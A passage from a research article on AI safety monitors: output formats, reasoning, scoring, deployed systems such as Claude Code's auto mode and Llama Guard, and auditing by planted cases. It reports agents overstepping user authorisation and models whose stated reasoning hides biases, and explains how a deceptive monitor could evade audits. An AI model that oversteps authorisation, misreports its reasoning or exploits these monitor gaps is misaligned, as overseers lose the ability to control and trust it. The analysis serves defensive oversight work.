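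Na also reports recall of 44.8% without reasoning and 10.1% with it at a 1% false-positive rate. The two figures come from different kinds of model, so reasoning may not account for the whole gap. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) found the same pattern in filters for images and text. The reasoning filter put 99.8% of its scores at zero or one and kept only about a tenth of its recall at a 1% false-positive rate.

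Reasoning doesn't always have this effect. In *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026), a model that grades answers about images was extremely confident (above 0.99) in 51.4% of its scores without a reasoning step and in 25.6% with one, so a company has to measure the effect on its own monitor. Most of the content filters' inputs also need only a single judgment, which made their task easy in that respect. Na expects reasoning to help where a policy has several steps or rules that combine. For example, checking whether a new roster breaks the limits on driving hours means adding up a week of shifts.

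### Token probabilities and stated numbers

A monitor's score can be a token probability or a number the model is asked to write, such as "confidence: 75". Most of the experiments by Chegini and colleagues use token probabilities. Software supplies the beginning of the answer, up to where the label belongs, and reads the probability the model assigns to each label as the next token. If "Unsafe" has a probability of 0.72 and "Safe" has 0.24, the score is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.24) = 0.75.

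Chegini and colleagues compared the two with QwQ-32B, using a prompt that asked for a label and a confidence from 0 to 100. These figures are the average recall for safety at a 1% false-positive rate.

| | Token probability | Stated number |
|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 30.6% | 10.0% |
| With reasoning | 16.8% | 15.5% |

The stated numbers caught nothing on five of the nine test sets without reasoning, and on four with it. Yet the two kinds of score ranked inputs in much the same order, with average correlations above 0.8. The stated numbers failed because they were too coarse. If a model writes "95" for 4% of the safe inputs and never goes higher, any threshold will flag either none of them or at least 4%, so the user cannot set one that flags exactly 1%.

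*The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) also finds good ranking but poor resolution. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026), stated confidences took at most 12 different values on any dataset. The researchers then calculated an expected value from the probabilities the model gave to each possible digit, which produced at least 630 different scores.

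Giving the model a longer scale doesn't solve this. When two large open models chose a number from 0 to 100 in *Rescaling confidence* (2026), over 92% of the probability among their five most likely tokens fell on multiples of five. An honest monitor therefore uses far less of the scale's capacity than a dishonest one could. Some models also cluster their scores near one end of the scale. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), two of the four models grading solutions to research-level mathematics from 1 to 10 gave nearly everything a score close to 10, while the other two spread their scores widely.

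Token probabilities aren't better for every purpose. According to *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), earlier studies disagree about whether token probabilities or stated confidence scores are more reliable, and the answer can depend on how researchers measure reliability. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) traced stated confidence to an internal signal that token probabilities only partly explain, so a stated number is more than a rounded token probability. But a company that wants to hold false alarms at 1% needs fine distinctions near its threshold. The evidence favours token probabilities for this, though the company can use them only if the model's supplier makes them available.

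The haulage company's software can use a precise score without passing it on to the recipient. It can read a token probability to four decimal places, compare it with the threshold and pass on only one of three labels, such as "escalate".

### Rankings that labels hide

Suppose the haulage monitor labels four proposed actions, and the software records the probability of "block" behind each label.

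| Proposed action | Probability of "block" | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Delete last year's rosters | 0.97 | block |
| Forward the driver's message | 0.58 | block |
| Refund a customer who has no receipt | 0.46 | allow |
| Order the usual fuel | 0.02 | allow |

An overseer with time to check two of these should probably look at the driver's message and the refund, where the monitor was least sure. The labels don't show this uncertainty, so an overseer relying on them might think that forwarding the message was as bad as deleting the rosters, and that the refund was as routine as the fuel.

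Even a numerical verdict loses information if the monitor reports only its most likely score. Suppose it gives the driver's message a 60% chance of scoring 4 and a 40% chance of scoring 8, and gives a changed delivery slot a 60% chance of 4 and a 40% chance of 2. The most likely score is 4 for both, but the averages are 5.6 and 3.2. A company that escalates scores of 5 or more would catch the driver's message only if it used the average.

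Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had four models judge which of two chatbot answers people preferred. They compared each model's most likely score with the average of its possible scores, weighted by probability. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons of the two methods. When GPT-4o scored answers separately from 1 to 9 without reasoning, its most likely scores tied in 17% of pairs on one benchmark. In 72% of those ties, the averages favoured the answer that people preferred, so the model's probabilities contained information that its most likely score left out. A scale from 1 to 99 didn't reduce the ties, which rose to 20% of pairs.

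Wang and colleagues also found that reasoning narrowed the spread of scores. Removing the reasoning raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 72.7% to 79.3% when they used the average score, but only from 69.6% to 72.2% when they used the most likely score. By contrast, reasoning usually helped when the judge saw both answers together and only named the better one, especially with smaller models. All four models are old, and the task was to predict preferences between texts, not to detect harm. Still, the result matches Apple's on the main point, that reasoning can improve a verdict while destroying the gradations in the scores behind it.

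### Fixing the format without forbidding reasoning

Researchers have separately studied whether required output formats make models less capable. In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that models reasoned worse when they had to answer in formats such as JSON, which arranges text in named fields for software to read. Stricter formats generally made their reasoning worse. Later work has narrowed that claim considerably.

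In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested ten models on mathematics, science and logic puzzles. All six models with public weights lost accuracy when they had to answer in a set format such as JSON, by between 1 and 9 points on average. Asking for the format lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 points, and using software to block invalid tokens lowered it by another 1.6. Three newer commercial models lost almost nothing when they were only asked for the format, and some of their scores improved. One of them, GPT-5.4-nano, did much worse when software enforced formats other than JSON.

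Requiring a strict format seems to reduce accuracy more when a task is close to the limit of the model's ability. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) had models solve hard mathematics problems while filling in a long JSON form with fields for the approach, each step and its verification. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% with or without the form. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5%, largely because it ran out of space before finishing. Lee and colleagues had found no loss for the same model, and Fan's more demanding form probably explains the difference. GPT-4o-mini lost 28 points even with four times the space. Claude Opus 4.7, a much stronger model, fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on competition problems near its limit, a difference of seven answers out of 133. Fan also cites a causal analysis by Yuan and colleagues (2026) that found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios, which is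 consistent with Fan's results on easy problems.

For a monitor, the most useful result is Fan's comparison of four ways of getting an answer from GPT-4o-mini.

| Required output | Accuracy on hard mathematics |
|---|---|
| Free reasoning, then an answer | 60% |
| Any valid JSON | 51% |
| The long JSON form | 34% |
| A forced function call | 10% |

A function call is a structured command that a model sends to other software. When Fan forced the model to send one immediately, it filled in the answer without reasoning first. The 50-point drop therefore comes more from the loss of reasoning than from any difficulty with the format. When models instead reasoned freely and then converted the result to JSON, Haiku recovered 80% of the accuracy it had lost to the required format, and GPT-4o-mini recovered 87%. Lee and colleagues also recovered most of the loss by separating the two steps.

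A designer can easily forbid reasoning by accident. If the haulage company's form has a field for the decision followed by one for the reason, a monitor that does no hidden thinking writes the decision first, and the reason cannot affect it. Putting the reason field first lets the monitor reason before it decides, and software can delete the reasoning before anyone sees the verdict. The final one-word format then reduces accuracy little or not at all, because a single label leaves the monitor almost no structure to manage.

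These experiments suggest that forbidding written reasoning reduces accuracy only slightly on simple classification but greatly on problems with many steps. None of the studies tested contested cases, where the loss may fall anywhere between the two. Claude Code's monitor, which reasons only about the actions it flags, is consistent with these findings.

### What a fixed list cannot express

A monitor limited to fixed codes can't report a problem that no code covers, even if its scores are well calibrated and it has unlimited time to think. Suppose the scheduling agent starts giving the worst routes to drivers who complained about their hours. Each assignment is lawful and exposes no data. If the company's codes cover only privacy, theft and road safety, the monitor has no code for this pattern, though it could have described it in prose.

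Written reasoning helps a monitor apply a new rule once somebody has noticed a gap in the existing rules and added it. In *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025), filters that reasoned did 3–4% better than those that didn't on custom policies they received only at the time of use. The benefit grew as policies differed more from the categories in the training data, and full-length reasoning worked better than a single sentence. Because the researchers supplied these policies in writing, the experiment doesn't show that a monitor would recognise a harm its rules don't cover, or that it could report one if its list had no suitable label.

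Sometimes none of the listed answers is right because the question rests on an unfounded assumption. An agent might ask to dock the pay of "the driver who caused Tuesday's accident" when nobody has established who caused it. "Allow" accepts the accusation, and "block" might just mean that the penalty is too harsh. Reasoning models may be poor at noticing such cases. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a set of tests that includes unanswerable science and mathematics questions, reports that they fail on questions without a proper answer.

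Divided opinion is harder to represent. If half of a panel would score forwarding the driver's message at 2 and the other half at 10, the average is 6, the same as for a case that everyone considers moderately serious. Showing the whole distribution would distinguish the two cases, but a model's spread of probabilities reflects its own uncertainty and need not match how people divide. Accuracy figures often leave out cases that divide people. On one of their two benchmarks, Wang and colleagues calculated accuracy only for the 1,132 of 1,814 comparisons on which the human judges were unanimous. They included the rest in a separate measure that used the average human judgment.

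### The price of "escalate" and "none of these"

An overseer has to handle every case the monitor escalates. If the monitor escalates 300 contested actions a day and wrongly escalates 2% of the other 9,700, the overseer receives 494 cases. At three minutes each, that is nearly 25 hours of work. A monitor can also avoid ever giving a wrong verdict by escalating instead.

The company can keep that choice out of the monitor's hands by letting software escalate according to the score. Suppose that wrongly allowing a bad action costs 10 units, wrongly blocking a good one costs 1, and a review costs 0.5 and always reaches the right decision. If p is the probability that the action is bad, the expected costs are:

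- allow: 10p
- block: 1 − p
- escalate: 0.5

Escalating is cheapest when p is between 5% and 50%. The rule works only if the scores are reliable and some of them fall in that range. Nearly all of the image and text filter's scores are at the extremes, so it would escalate almost nothing, even if many of its verdicts were wrong. For a company that relies on escalation, losing intermediate scores may therefore matter more than losing a few points of accuracy.

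Software can't derive "none of these" from the same score, because a monitor may be quite sure that docking a driver's pay is acceptable without questioning whether he caused the accident. The list of answers has to include that option, and its wording matters. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) added "Unknown" to the possible answers and varied how it was worded and presented. As its title indicates, models sometimes choose such an option because of how the prompt is written. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) uses separate instructions for abstaining when the model is unsure and abstaining when none of the choices is correct. A company could use two labels for the same distinction, so that an overseer knows whether to weigh a difficult case or correct a faulty question.

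Evidence on how well models use such options is mixed. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) let automated judges answer "not applicable" when grading chatbot conversations. On whether the chatbot had recovered from its errors, one judge tended to give that option more probability when more human graders had chosen it, with a correlation of 0.62 over 25 conversations. On another dataset, the same judge abstained on eight answers, six of which human graders had given the highest mark. Those graders had no "not applicable" option, so it is unclear from their marks whether the judge was wrong to abstain. The haulage company would have the same problem if its review panel could answer only "allow" or "block", because every "none of these" would count as an error, even one that exposed a bad question.

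## Deployed systems: how verdicts and reasons are combined in practice

Several companies run monitors on real work, and most of these monitors combine a short verdict with written reasons. The best documented is the monitor behind Claude Code's "auto mode", which decides whether the coding agent's actions may run without the user's approval.

### Two tests in a row

Most of the agent's actions never reach the monitor. Ordinary software lets the agent read and search files, and edit files inside the project folder, where the user can undo a change. The monitor reviews the rest, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside that folder.

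In the first stage, the monitor is instructed to "err on the side of blocking" and outputs a single token, yes to block or no to allow. If it outputs no, the action runs. If it outputs yes, the same model reads the same prompt again, but the last instruction is now to reason carefully, and this second decision is final. Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026, when the monitor ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

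| | Acceptable actions blocked (n = 10,000) | Real overeager actions missed (n = 52) | Synthetic data leaks missed (n = 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is one where the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. For example, a user asked the agent to cancel a job, and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The synthetic leaks are attempts to send secrets out of the company, and Anthropic generated them for the test.

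The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it can't catch anything the first stage missed, because it never sees those actions. The recall of the whole system is the first stage's recall multiplied by the share of its correct flags that the second stage upholds:

recall of both stages = 0.934 × 0.889 = 0.83

A second test applied only to flagged cases can lower recall or leave it unchanged, but it can't raise it, because it can't catch anything the first stage missed. Here it released about 11% of the overeager actions that the first stage had caught. To raise recall, a designer would have to apply the second test to some of the allowed actions too, which would require extra reasoning.

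Adding the second stage may still be worthwhile. On the haulage company's day of 100 bad actions and 9,900 acceptable ones, the first stage alone would raise about 935 flags, 10% of them correct. Both stages together would raise about 123, 68% of them correct. The company would catch 83 bad actions instead of 93, but an overseer could realistically read every flag.

The two stages differ both in whether the monitor reasons and in how cautious its instructions are, so these figures do not show how reasoning affects accuracy. Dropping "err on the side of blocking" would probably reduce false alarms and raise misses even without reasoning. A fair test would compare monitors with and without reasoning at the same false-positive rate, as Apple's *Reasoning's Razor* does. Anthropic doesn't report how many dangerous actions the one-token stage would miss if its threshold were set to produce only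 0.4% false alarms.

The 17% is also imprecise. Nine misses out of 52 would give that figure, with a 95% confidence interval from about 9% to 30%. The 52 actions came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed. The 6.6% doesn't correspond to a whole number of cases, and Anthropic does not explain why.

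### Misjudged consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had identified the dangerous action but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the agent overwrites the project's shared history. The monitor detects the overwriting but treats the request as permission for it. Anthropic tried rewording the prompt to fix this, but found no change that did more good than harm.

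One would expect this kind of error in contested cases, where the facts are clear but it is hard to judge what they justify. The haulage monitor could make the same mistake with the driver's message. If a supervisor had once asked the agent to "keep me posted on the drivers", the monitor might take that as permission for the agent to pass on a medical disclosure.

The monitor's input also affects these errors. Anthropic normally removes the agent's own messages and tool results from that input. When it restored them, the monitor did worse on overeager actions. A version given only the agent's commands, without the user's messages, missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions the user had clearly requested.

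The current rules define consent more tightly. According to Anthropic's documentation, a user who wants to clear a block must name both the action and what makes it dangerous, so "you can force-push" is not enough without the branch name. The approval normally covers one action. A user's consent cannot override what Anthropic calls "hard deny" rules. The built-in one forbids sending data outside the user's trusted systems, and a company can write more in ordinary prose.

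### What the agent and the user learn from a denial

When the monitor blocks an action, the agent receives the denial, a reason, and an instruction to look for a safer route without trying to get around the block. In most sessions the reason is now only the name of the rule the action broke, such as "[Data Exfiltration]", so the monitor's output is more than a bare verdict but much narrower than a free-text report.

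A dishonest monitor can communicate little through a rule name. Choosing one of 50 rules would convey less than 6 bits, and the wording of each rule was fixed before the monitor saw the case. But the agent also learns less. The scheduling agent would know from a label such as "[Health Data]" to stop forwarding the driver's message, but it wouldn't learn that it could ask him to report the blackouts himself.

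The user sees the rule name too, in an on-screen notice and in a list of recent denials. Anthropic added reasons to both, according to a release note. From the list, the user can read the blocked command, look up the full text of the rule and tell the agent to try again. The user can therefore check the command and the rule without relying on the monitor's account of the case.

After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the monitor stops deciding and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. This limit also restricts how much an agent can learn by resubmitting slightly altered actions, the repetition channel that Garby and colleagues describe. The safeguard is now weaker in unattended runs. The March design ended the run when the limit was reached, but according to the current documentation, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent keeps working.

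Claude Code also denies an action if the monitor's answer is missing or unreadable, so a monitor crash can't let anything through. The user sees a different message in that case, because a technical failure calls for a different response than a broken rule does.

OpenAI has kept fuller reasons in Codex. According to its documentation, a denied agent receives a rationale and must find "a materially safer path" or stop and ask. The rationale can help an honest agent find a safer route, but a dishonest agent could use it to word its next request to get past the reviewer. OpenAI watches for attempts to game the reviewer and stops the run after repeated denials.

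### Comparing the monitor with tired people

Auto mode began as an optional preview and is now the default mode for interactive Claude Code sessions in a terminal or VS Code. The monitor runs by default on Claude Sonnet 5, a newer model than the one in the March table, or on Anthropic's servers as part of the agent's own requests. Its current error rates may therefore differ from the published ones.

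To justify the change, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the monitor with human review. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who believed they were taking part in a general coding study. Partway through, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The monitor blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that testers had approved, and allowed only 6 that testers had refused.

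Fatigue explains part of the result. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. But 17% is very low, so most testers weren't reading closely even at the start. They were working in a test environment with no code of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful than an engineer with access to a live database. The test also counted only dangerous commands, so a monitor that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

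Data from real use shows the same pattern but is harder to interpret. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions. Users chose their own mode, and those doing riskier work may have preferred manual approval.

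A third comparison provides little evidence about the monitor, mainly because the agents themselves resisted the attacks. Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the attacks succeeded against the three Claude models running in auto mode. With permission checks switched off, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was still only 0.09%. If that average covers the same three models, about two of 2,160 attempts succeeded, which left the monitor almost nothing to prevent.

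The same evaluation is more informative about Codex, where attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time in Auto-review mode. Auto-review therefore appears to have stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. OpenAI has since released a new version of it. Anthropic commissioned the evaluation, and Trajectory Labs replaced both products' browser extensions, including their safeguards, with its own browser tools.

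Apollo Research tested the monitor against a malicious agent by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the monitor more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the revised monitor caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had caught. Over all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement came from the added information and did not require the monitor to write more.

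### Category codes in Llama Guard

Llama Guard, a family of models from Meta, judges messages in a conversation between a person and a chatbot, whereas Claude Code's monitor judges actions. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) describe a model that reads a list of prohibited categories and the conversation, then outputs "safe" or "unsafe". If the output is "unsafe", a second line lists the codes of the categories that the message violates. The model writes no reasoning. A developer who wants a finer score than these two labels can use the probability that the model assigns to "unsafe" as the first token.

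Llama Guard's output goes to the developer's software, which might withhold the chatbot's reply or replace it with a standard refusal. The person in the conversation needn't see that output or know that Llama Guard exists.

Llama Guard 3 has 14 categories, numbered S1 to S14. If the model can report any combination of them, its output can carry up to 14 bits, counting "safe" as the empty combination. But it writes the codes as a list, and "S2, S7" is a different output from "S7, S2". If the software passes the list on unsorted, the maximum rises to almost 38 bits. Sorting the codes removes the extra capacity without reducing accuracy.

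S7 covers privacy, so a message that reveals the driver's blackouts might receive the labels "unsafe" and "S7". None of the 14 categories covers the danger of letting him keep driving, so the software would receive only the reason for keeping his secret. A developer can add a category by editing the list in the prompt.

Meta built an unusually strict version of this format to save memory. According to its model card, Llama Guard 3-1B, which is small enough for a phone, needs only about 20 of the roughly 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary. Meta removed the parts of the output layer that produced the others, saving 131 megabytes. The resulting model can't write an explanation or a plea to the user, whatever its instructions, because it can't produce the words. This restriction is similar to the low-bandwidth Oracle's list of permitted outputs.

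### A written policy and visible reasoning

*Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a pair of models with public weights that reason about how a written policy applies to a piece of content and then give a conclusion. The developer supplies both the policy and the content, can read the reasoning, and can change the policy without retraining the models.

The haulage company could write a policy saying that agents must keep health disclosures private unless silence would endanger other people. The model would have to consider both the rule and its exception in the driver's case. If it concluded that two blackouts posed no danger to others, the company could see where it went wrong and add a clause on fitness to drive. With Llama Guard, the company would know that the label was wrong but not why.

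The developer also decides how much of the model's output the next recipient gets. OpenAI's guide to the model describes outputs ranging from a bare 0 or 1 to a label with a policy reference or a written rationale. OpenAI intends the raw reasoning for developers and safety specialists and advises against showing it to the general public.

| System | What the monitor emits | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
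| Claude Code auto mode | block or allow, usually with a rule name for a block | the agent and the user |
| Codex Auto-review | approve or deny, with a rationale | the agent |
| Llama Guard | safe or unsafe, with category codes | the developer's software |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | reasoning, then a label in the developer's format | the developer, who decides what to pass on |

Visible reasoning exposes the developer to the risks of free text. A deceptive model could write a persuasive argument for its label, and the developer's engineers might rewrite a sound policy in response. OpenAI's announcement instead names time and computing power as the main drawbacks, and adds that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still be more accurate. In its own products, OpenAI runs small, fast classifiers first and uses a reasoning model on the content they flag, much as Claude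 Code does.

### Delphi's moral verdicts

Delphi came closer than any of these systems to giving bare verdicts on contested cases. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI put it online in October 2021 and invited the public to type in any situation. It replied with a short judgment such as "it's okay" or "it's rude". Jiang, Hwang and colleagues had trained it on 1.7 million judgments about everyday situations (*Can Machines Learn Morality?*, 2021). It could respond to small changes in wording. For instance, it condemned killing a bear but accepted killing one to save a child.

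Users soon found that Delphi approved of genocide if it made everybody happy, and that it ranked groups of people by race and sex. It gave these answers with the same confidence as its sensible ones, and gave no reasons that would have helped users tell them apart.

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, object to the whole approach of training systems to give moral verdicts from crowdworkers' opinions. They argue that a system that answers "it's wrong" presents a description of what some people think as a moral ruling. Combining many opinions into one label also hides disagreement and favours the majority among the labellers. In their view, nobody is accountable for the verdict, because the system can't explain or defend it as a person could.

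Jiang and colleagues replied that Delphi was a research prototype that predicted people's judgments, and that nobody should use it for moral advice. They argued that AI systems already make choices with moral consequences, so researchers need to study how such systems might learn human norms. In their view, teaching a machine to take account of those norms is different from giving it authority over people. The journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025), is more explicit about Delphi's limits. It describes Delphi as a predictor of the judgments of participants in the United States, and reports limited cultural awareness and pervasive biases. It also explores a hybrid system that combines the learned judgments with explicit moral principles.

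The reply convincingly explains what the researchers intended, but it doesn't address the format. "It's wrong" sounds like a ruling even with a disclaimer elsewhere on the page, and in the bridge dilemma a sentence of advice with no argument swayed people about as much as advice with one. A label such as "most of the people we asked would object" would be nearly as short and describe the output accurately. If the company's monitor was trained on a panel's past decisions, its labels could read "the panel would probably block this", which leaves the overseer free to disagree with the panel.

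### Speed and cost as motives

Designers of these systems rarely cite fear of manipulation by the monitor as their reason for short outputs. Anthropic does worry that the agent could persuade the monitor, so it hides the agent's prose from the monitor. It gives cost as the reason for the one-token first stage. Most actions pass that stage, so the company pays for written reasoning only on the few that don't. The second stage can also reuse most of the first stage's computation because the two share almost the whole prompt.

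Even a small overhead matters when a monitor checks every action. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, warned of a small effect on token use, cost and delay. In August 2026, when Anthropic made auto mode the default on its individual and team plans, it stopped charging users on those plans for the monitor's tokens.

False alarms can be a bigger problem than computing costs, because annoyed users switch the protection off. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code's users had at some point turned off permission checks or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off. OpenAI chose somewhat lower recall for its automatic code reviewer, on the grounds that people bypass a check that is slow or noisy.

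Restricting a monitor's output to save money can also block manipulation, as it does in the pruned Llama Guard. But a company that never regarded the restriction as a safeguard has no reason to keep it if reasoning becomes cheap or users complain that a label like "[Data Exfiltration]" doesn't give them enough information.

### When the monitor itself means to deceive

Deployment gives a company good evidence of how much a monitor disrupts work, because it can count how often the monitor interrupts, how often users overrule it and how often the agent finds another way to proceed. False alarms are also fairly easy to measure, since somebody usually wants the blocked action to go ahead. Misses are harder to measure, because a harmful action that the monitor allowed is recorded as a miss only if someone notices the harm.

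All of these measurements assume that the monitor is trying to do its job. Anthropic's threat model gives four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous (excessive zeal, an honest mistake, hijacking by an attacker and goals of its own), but none of them concerns the monitor. Apollo's attacks came from a simulated malicious agent, and Trajectory Labs' came from the material the agents read. Neither evaluation tested a monitor with secret instructions to let certain actions through.

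A deceptive monitor could do well on every test described here. An honest monitor with Claude Code's published miss rate would let through about 17 of the haulage company's 100 bad actions each day, and a sample of 52 could not reveal that a monitor had deliberately let through one more. Even someone who examined that decision might not find it suspicious, because most honest misses come from misjudged consent, and a deliberate miss would look the same if the session contained a request that could pass for permission.

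The monitor and the agent may also be the same model. If Sonnet 5 is unavailable or a company's rules exclude it, Claude Code normally uses the session's own model for the review. Any hidden goal in that model could then affect both the action it proposes and its verdict on that action, and more data on ordinary errors wouldn't reveal the problem.

Some protection doesn't depend on the monitor's honesty. An administrator can write "deny" rules that ordinary software enforces before the monitor sees the action, and neither the monitor nor the user can override them. The haulage company could use one to forbid its agents to delete rosters. But such rules match commands as written. Anthropic's documentation warns that a rule requiring approval for commands that begin with "git push" won't catch the same operation with an extra option between the two words. Such rules can reliably stop only actions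 that somebody has described exactly, so they don't cover cases like the driver's message to the monitor.

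## Evidence on auditing: what can be checked from verdicts alone

Suppose the haulage monitor stops the agent from forwarding the driver's message, and a week later he blacks out at the wheel. The investigator finds one word in the record, "block". From that word, the investigator can't tell whether the monitor gave more weight to the driver's request for confidentiality or overlooked the second blackout, which of the company's rules it applied, or whether it would also have blocked a message to the company doctor. If the monitor had answered "allow" and the driver had lost his job, the driver would have the same difficulty. He might be able to prove that he fainted at home on his days off, but he couldn't know whether that fact would have changed the verdict.

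*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) sets out what a record of a decision must contain. The record must be true, and a reader should be able to use it to explain the decision, determine its scope, repeat it and challenge it. Brandes turns these uses into ten questions. A log of bare verdicts covers two of them, who decided and what the result was. It covers a third if the company also stores the material the monitor read.

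Ordinary software could fill several of the remaining gaps without any free text from the monitor, by attaching the version of the rules in force, a standard note on what "block" does not establish, and the address for appeals. But it can't supply the fact that decided the case or explain how the monitor applied a rule to it. The driver most needs these two things to contest the verdict.

### Whether written reasons report what drove the verdict

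A free-text report would give the investigator an account of the deciding fact, though the account might be wrong. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) measured how far models' answers follow the models' own values and whether the models disclose this. In one test, a user asks for an accurate estimate of something nobody can look up, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user adds that an estimate above a certain threshold will send money to a good cause, and a lower one will send it to a bad cause. A second version swaps the causes. The threshold is the model's median estimate when no donation is mentioned, so an unbiased model's estimates would send money to the good cause about half the time.

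Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave estimates that favored the good cause about 90% of the time, and GPT-5.6 did so about 58% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro and the open model Qwen3.6 often wrote in their reasoning that they were taking the donation into account. The Claude models often wrote that they would ignore the bet, then revised their estimates until they favored the good cause. In one run, where the good cause needed a figure below 40 million, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 54 million to 48 million, which it called its honest answer, then to 41 million and then 36 million. The models mostly didn't mention the bias in the replies that users see.

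In another test, closer to a monitor's work, coding agents picked the best of four answers to each question. One model had written all the answers, but a file attributed them at random to four different models. On mathematical proofs, Claude Code chose the answer labelled as Claude Opus 3 in 37% of cases and the one labelled as GPT-4o in 26%, where an unbiased judge would choose each 25% of the time. OpenAI's Codex favoured its own company's label on general questions but not on proofs. Betley and colleagues checked 250 runs per agent on each set of questions, and the agent's text for the user never mentioned that the labels had played a part. The bias disappeared when they told the agents to load only the questions and answers. A company worried that its monitor favours agents from the monitor's own maker could similarly hide the agents' identities from the monitor.

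When a user asked for research on whether to take a new job, Claude models described the literature as more favourable to changing jobs if the offer came from Anthropic. Most of the models tested mentioned a possible bias in under 1% of runs. Claude Fable 5 noted a possible conflict of interest in 57.6% of its reasoning summaries when Anthropic made the offer, though mentioning a conflict doesn't amount to admitting that it changed the answer.

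These tests show that a current model can write a detailed, fluent account of its reasoning that misstates what influenced its answer. Many of the biases were small, though, and the giraffe question is artificial. The results also don't support ranking the models, because Betley and colleagues developed most of the tests on Claude, which would tend to make Claude look worse, and because a model with weaker preferences has less to leak.

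Earlier measurements used hints. A researcher adds a line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B" and, if the model switches to B, checks whether its reasoning mentions the professor. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a study by Chen and colleagues (2025) in which reasoning models that relied on a hint mentioned doing so less than 20% of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites work that found reasoning models considerably more faithful than other models, and other work in which reasoning that appeared faithful was still hard to monitor because it left out key factors. Researchers now learn less from hint tests because, as Betley and colleagues point out, hints often don't change recent models' answers.

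*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that the hint tests are too harsh, because reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. It also notes that a model may mention a hint while checking its answer even if the hint had no influence, so searching the reasoning for the hint can mislead whether or not the hint appears. This is a fair criticism of the measurements, but it helps the driver very little, because he can't dispute a decisive fact that the monitor's reasoning leaves out, even if the rest of the reasoning is accurate.

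An unfaithful reason can still be useful to the person it concerns. If the monitor writes that he blacked out while driving, he can show that he was at home, and the company can correct its records whatever caused the verdict. But he can't assume that refuting the stated reason would reverse the decision.

### Planting cases with known answers

An auditor can also test a monitor without reading its reasoning. The most direct way is to plant bad actions among the real ones and count how many the monitor allows, much as Apollo Research did with its synthetic attacks. Real misses are too rare to find efficiently by random sampling. On the haulage company's example day, the monitor allowed 9,811 actions, of which 10 were bad. A panel would have to review about 2,540 of the allowed actions, chosen at random, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one bad action.

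Suppose the monitor wrongly allows a fraction q of some kind of bad action. If its errors are independent, the chance that it gets all of n planted cases right is (1 − q)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, the company needs

(1 − q)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − q)

To have a 95% chance of catching at least one error, an auditor needs 59 planted cases if the monitor wrongly allows 5% of them, and 299 if it wrongly allows 1%. A monitor that gets all 59 right could still have a failure rate of 3% or 4%.

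The result also applies only to the kind of case the company planted. If the monitor secretly lets through inflated invoices from one fuel supplier, 59 planted attempts to delete the rosters will not expose this. Testing 20 kinds of case at the 5% level takes 1,180 planted cases, and a monitor that misbehaves only when it sees a certain phrase will pass every test unless one of the cases happens to contain that phrase.

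A single error is also weak evidence of deceit, because honest monitors make errors too. An honest monitor with the 17% miss rate that Anthropic published for Claude Code would miss about 10 of the 59. Even if the company knew that rate exactly, it would need about 680 planted cases to distinguish this monitor from a dishonest one that misses 22%, with a 5% risk of a false accusation and a 5% risk of overlooking the deceit.

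All these figures assume that the monitor can't recognise a planted case. If it recognises some of them and answers those correctly, the company needs many more:

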